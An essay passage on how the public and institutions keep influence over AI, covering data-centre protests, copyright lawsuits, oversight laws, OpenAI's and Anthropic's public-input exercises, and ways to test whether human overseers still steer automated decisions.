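*Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) describes a British survey in which 70 per cent of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. But respondents answered as individuals, and Devlin argues that people have more power when they act together. Her examples include lawsuits, marches against data centres and the tens of thousands of people who have written to their MPs about private data.

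Protests against data centres have had some effect, because AI needs land, water and electricity even where it doesn't need workers. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that local opposition helped to block or delay between late March and June 2025. But companies can often build in another town, so these campaigns affect where they build more than whether they build. The campaigns would have more influence if many towns agreed on the same conditions.

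Lawsuits against AI companies have had mixed results. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight such cases, counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful, so the authors got compensation but no say over training. In September 2026 the American government sided with the AI companies in another of these cases.

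Legislators have sometimes insisted on human participation. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, although therapists may still use it for paperwork. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. But in October 2025 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, and the next month the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on human oversight by up to 16 months.

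This record fits Jedlička's account better than one in which nobody resists, but few of the measures have been in force long enough to show whether they work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around such rules, and to try harder the more the rules cost them. The Illinois ban is a fairly easy case, because a country won't fall behind its rivals by going without AI therapists.

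### A thousand people and OpenAI's rulebook

AI companies have also tried asking the public how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a project it called collective alignment. It recruited about a thousand people from 19 countries and showed them questions on which values differ, each with several possible answers from a model. The participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by the rules in its Model Spec, the document that sets out what its models should and shouldn't do, and looked for differences between the model's rankings and the participants'.

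The participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, mainly as clarifications, and put off or rejected others. For example, many participants were willing to let models write political material for particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because it feared that people would use this for mass political targeting. It also declined for the time being to allow erotica for adults, although it said it had no objection in principle.

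The refusal on political material may well have been wise, but it shows that OpenAI was in charge. The company chose the participants, the questions and the method of comparison, and it kept the final say. The participants gave their rankings separately, so OpenAI collected a thousand individual preferences rather than a collective intention. In September 2026 the company wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, must be "democratically governed". A survey whose results the company is free to ignore falls well short of democratic governance.

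Anthropic tried a slightly more collective method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and researchers used the popular ones to train an experimental model. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models the next year, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, about respect for the rights of disabled people. The public's proposals did change the principles Anthropic used, but the company could have chosen not to adopt any of them.

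### When people take part but change nothing

The OpenAI survey involved plenty of participation but gave participants little influence. People participate in a system when they do something in it, such as vote, work or sign a form, and they have influence if they can steer it. Either can decline without the other. A town council that automates its traffic lights has removed human participation but can still have the lights retimed. A welfare officer who approves every decision a computer recommends still participates but may have no effect on those decisions.

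Kulveit and colleagues suggest many ways to measure human influence, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of large companies' decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and how much popular entertainment people still create. Most of these measure participation rather than influence. They would be useful warnings, but a country could do badly on all of them and still be able to change course. Their proposal to measure how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes comes closer to measuring influence, but they don't explain how to do it.

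A benefits office could test how much influence its staff have by planting mistakes. Suppose software recommends a decision in each of 1,000 cases, and an auditor secretly changes 50 of the recommendations to be clearly wrong. Officers who correct 45 of them are checking the software's work, while officers who correct only two are approving almost anything it recommends, however many officers the law requires the office to employ. Counting how often officers overrule the software in ordinary cases would be a much weaker test, since they may agree with it because it is usually right.

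To find out whether the public still has influence, researchers would have to watch what happens when its aims change. In a hypothetical city that uses AI to allocate public housing, the council votes in 2027 to give families with young children higher priority, and within two months more of them are getting homes. Eight years later, the council votes to do the same for disabled tenants. This time the change takes two years to have an effect, because only the supplier can alter the software and the staff who knew how to allocate homes by hand have left. The council has as many members as before and just as many people voted for them, but they have less influence. Evidence from one city would prove little, but the same trend across many cities and many kinds of decision would strongly support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If the delays stayed the same or got shorter while AI did more of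 the work, that would count against it.

This method fails if nobody asks for changes. Residents may be satisfied with how the software allocates homes, or they may have got used to it, as Winner's reverse adaptation predicts. The council could test whether it still has control by ordering a small, harmless change in how the software ranks applicants and timing how long the change takes to appear in the decisions.
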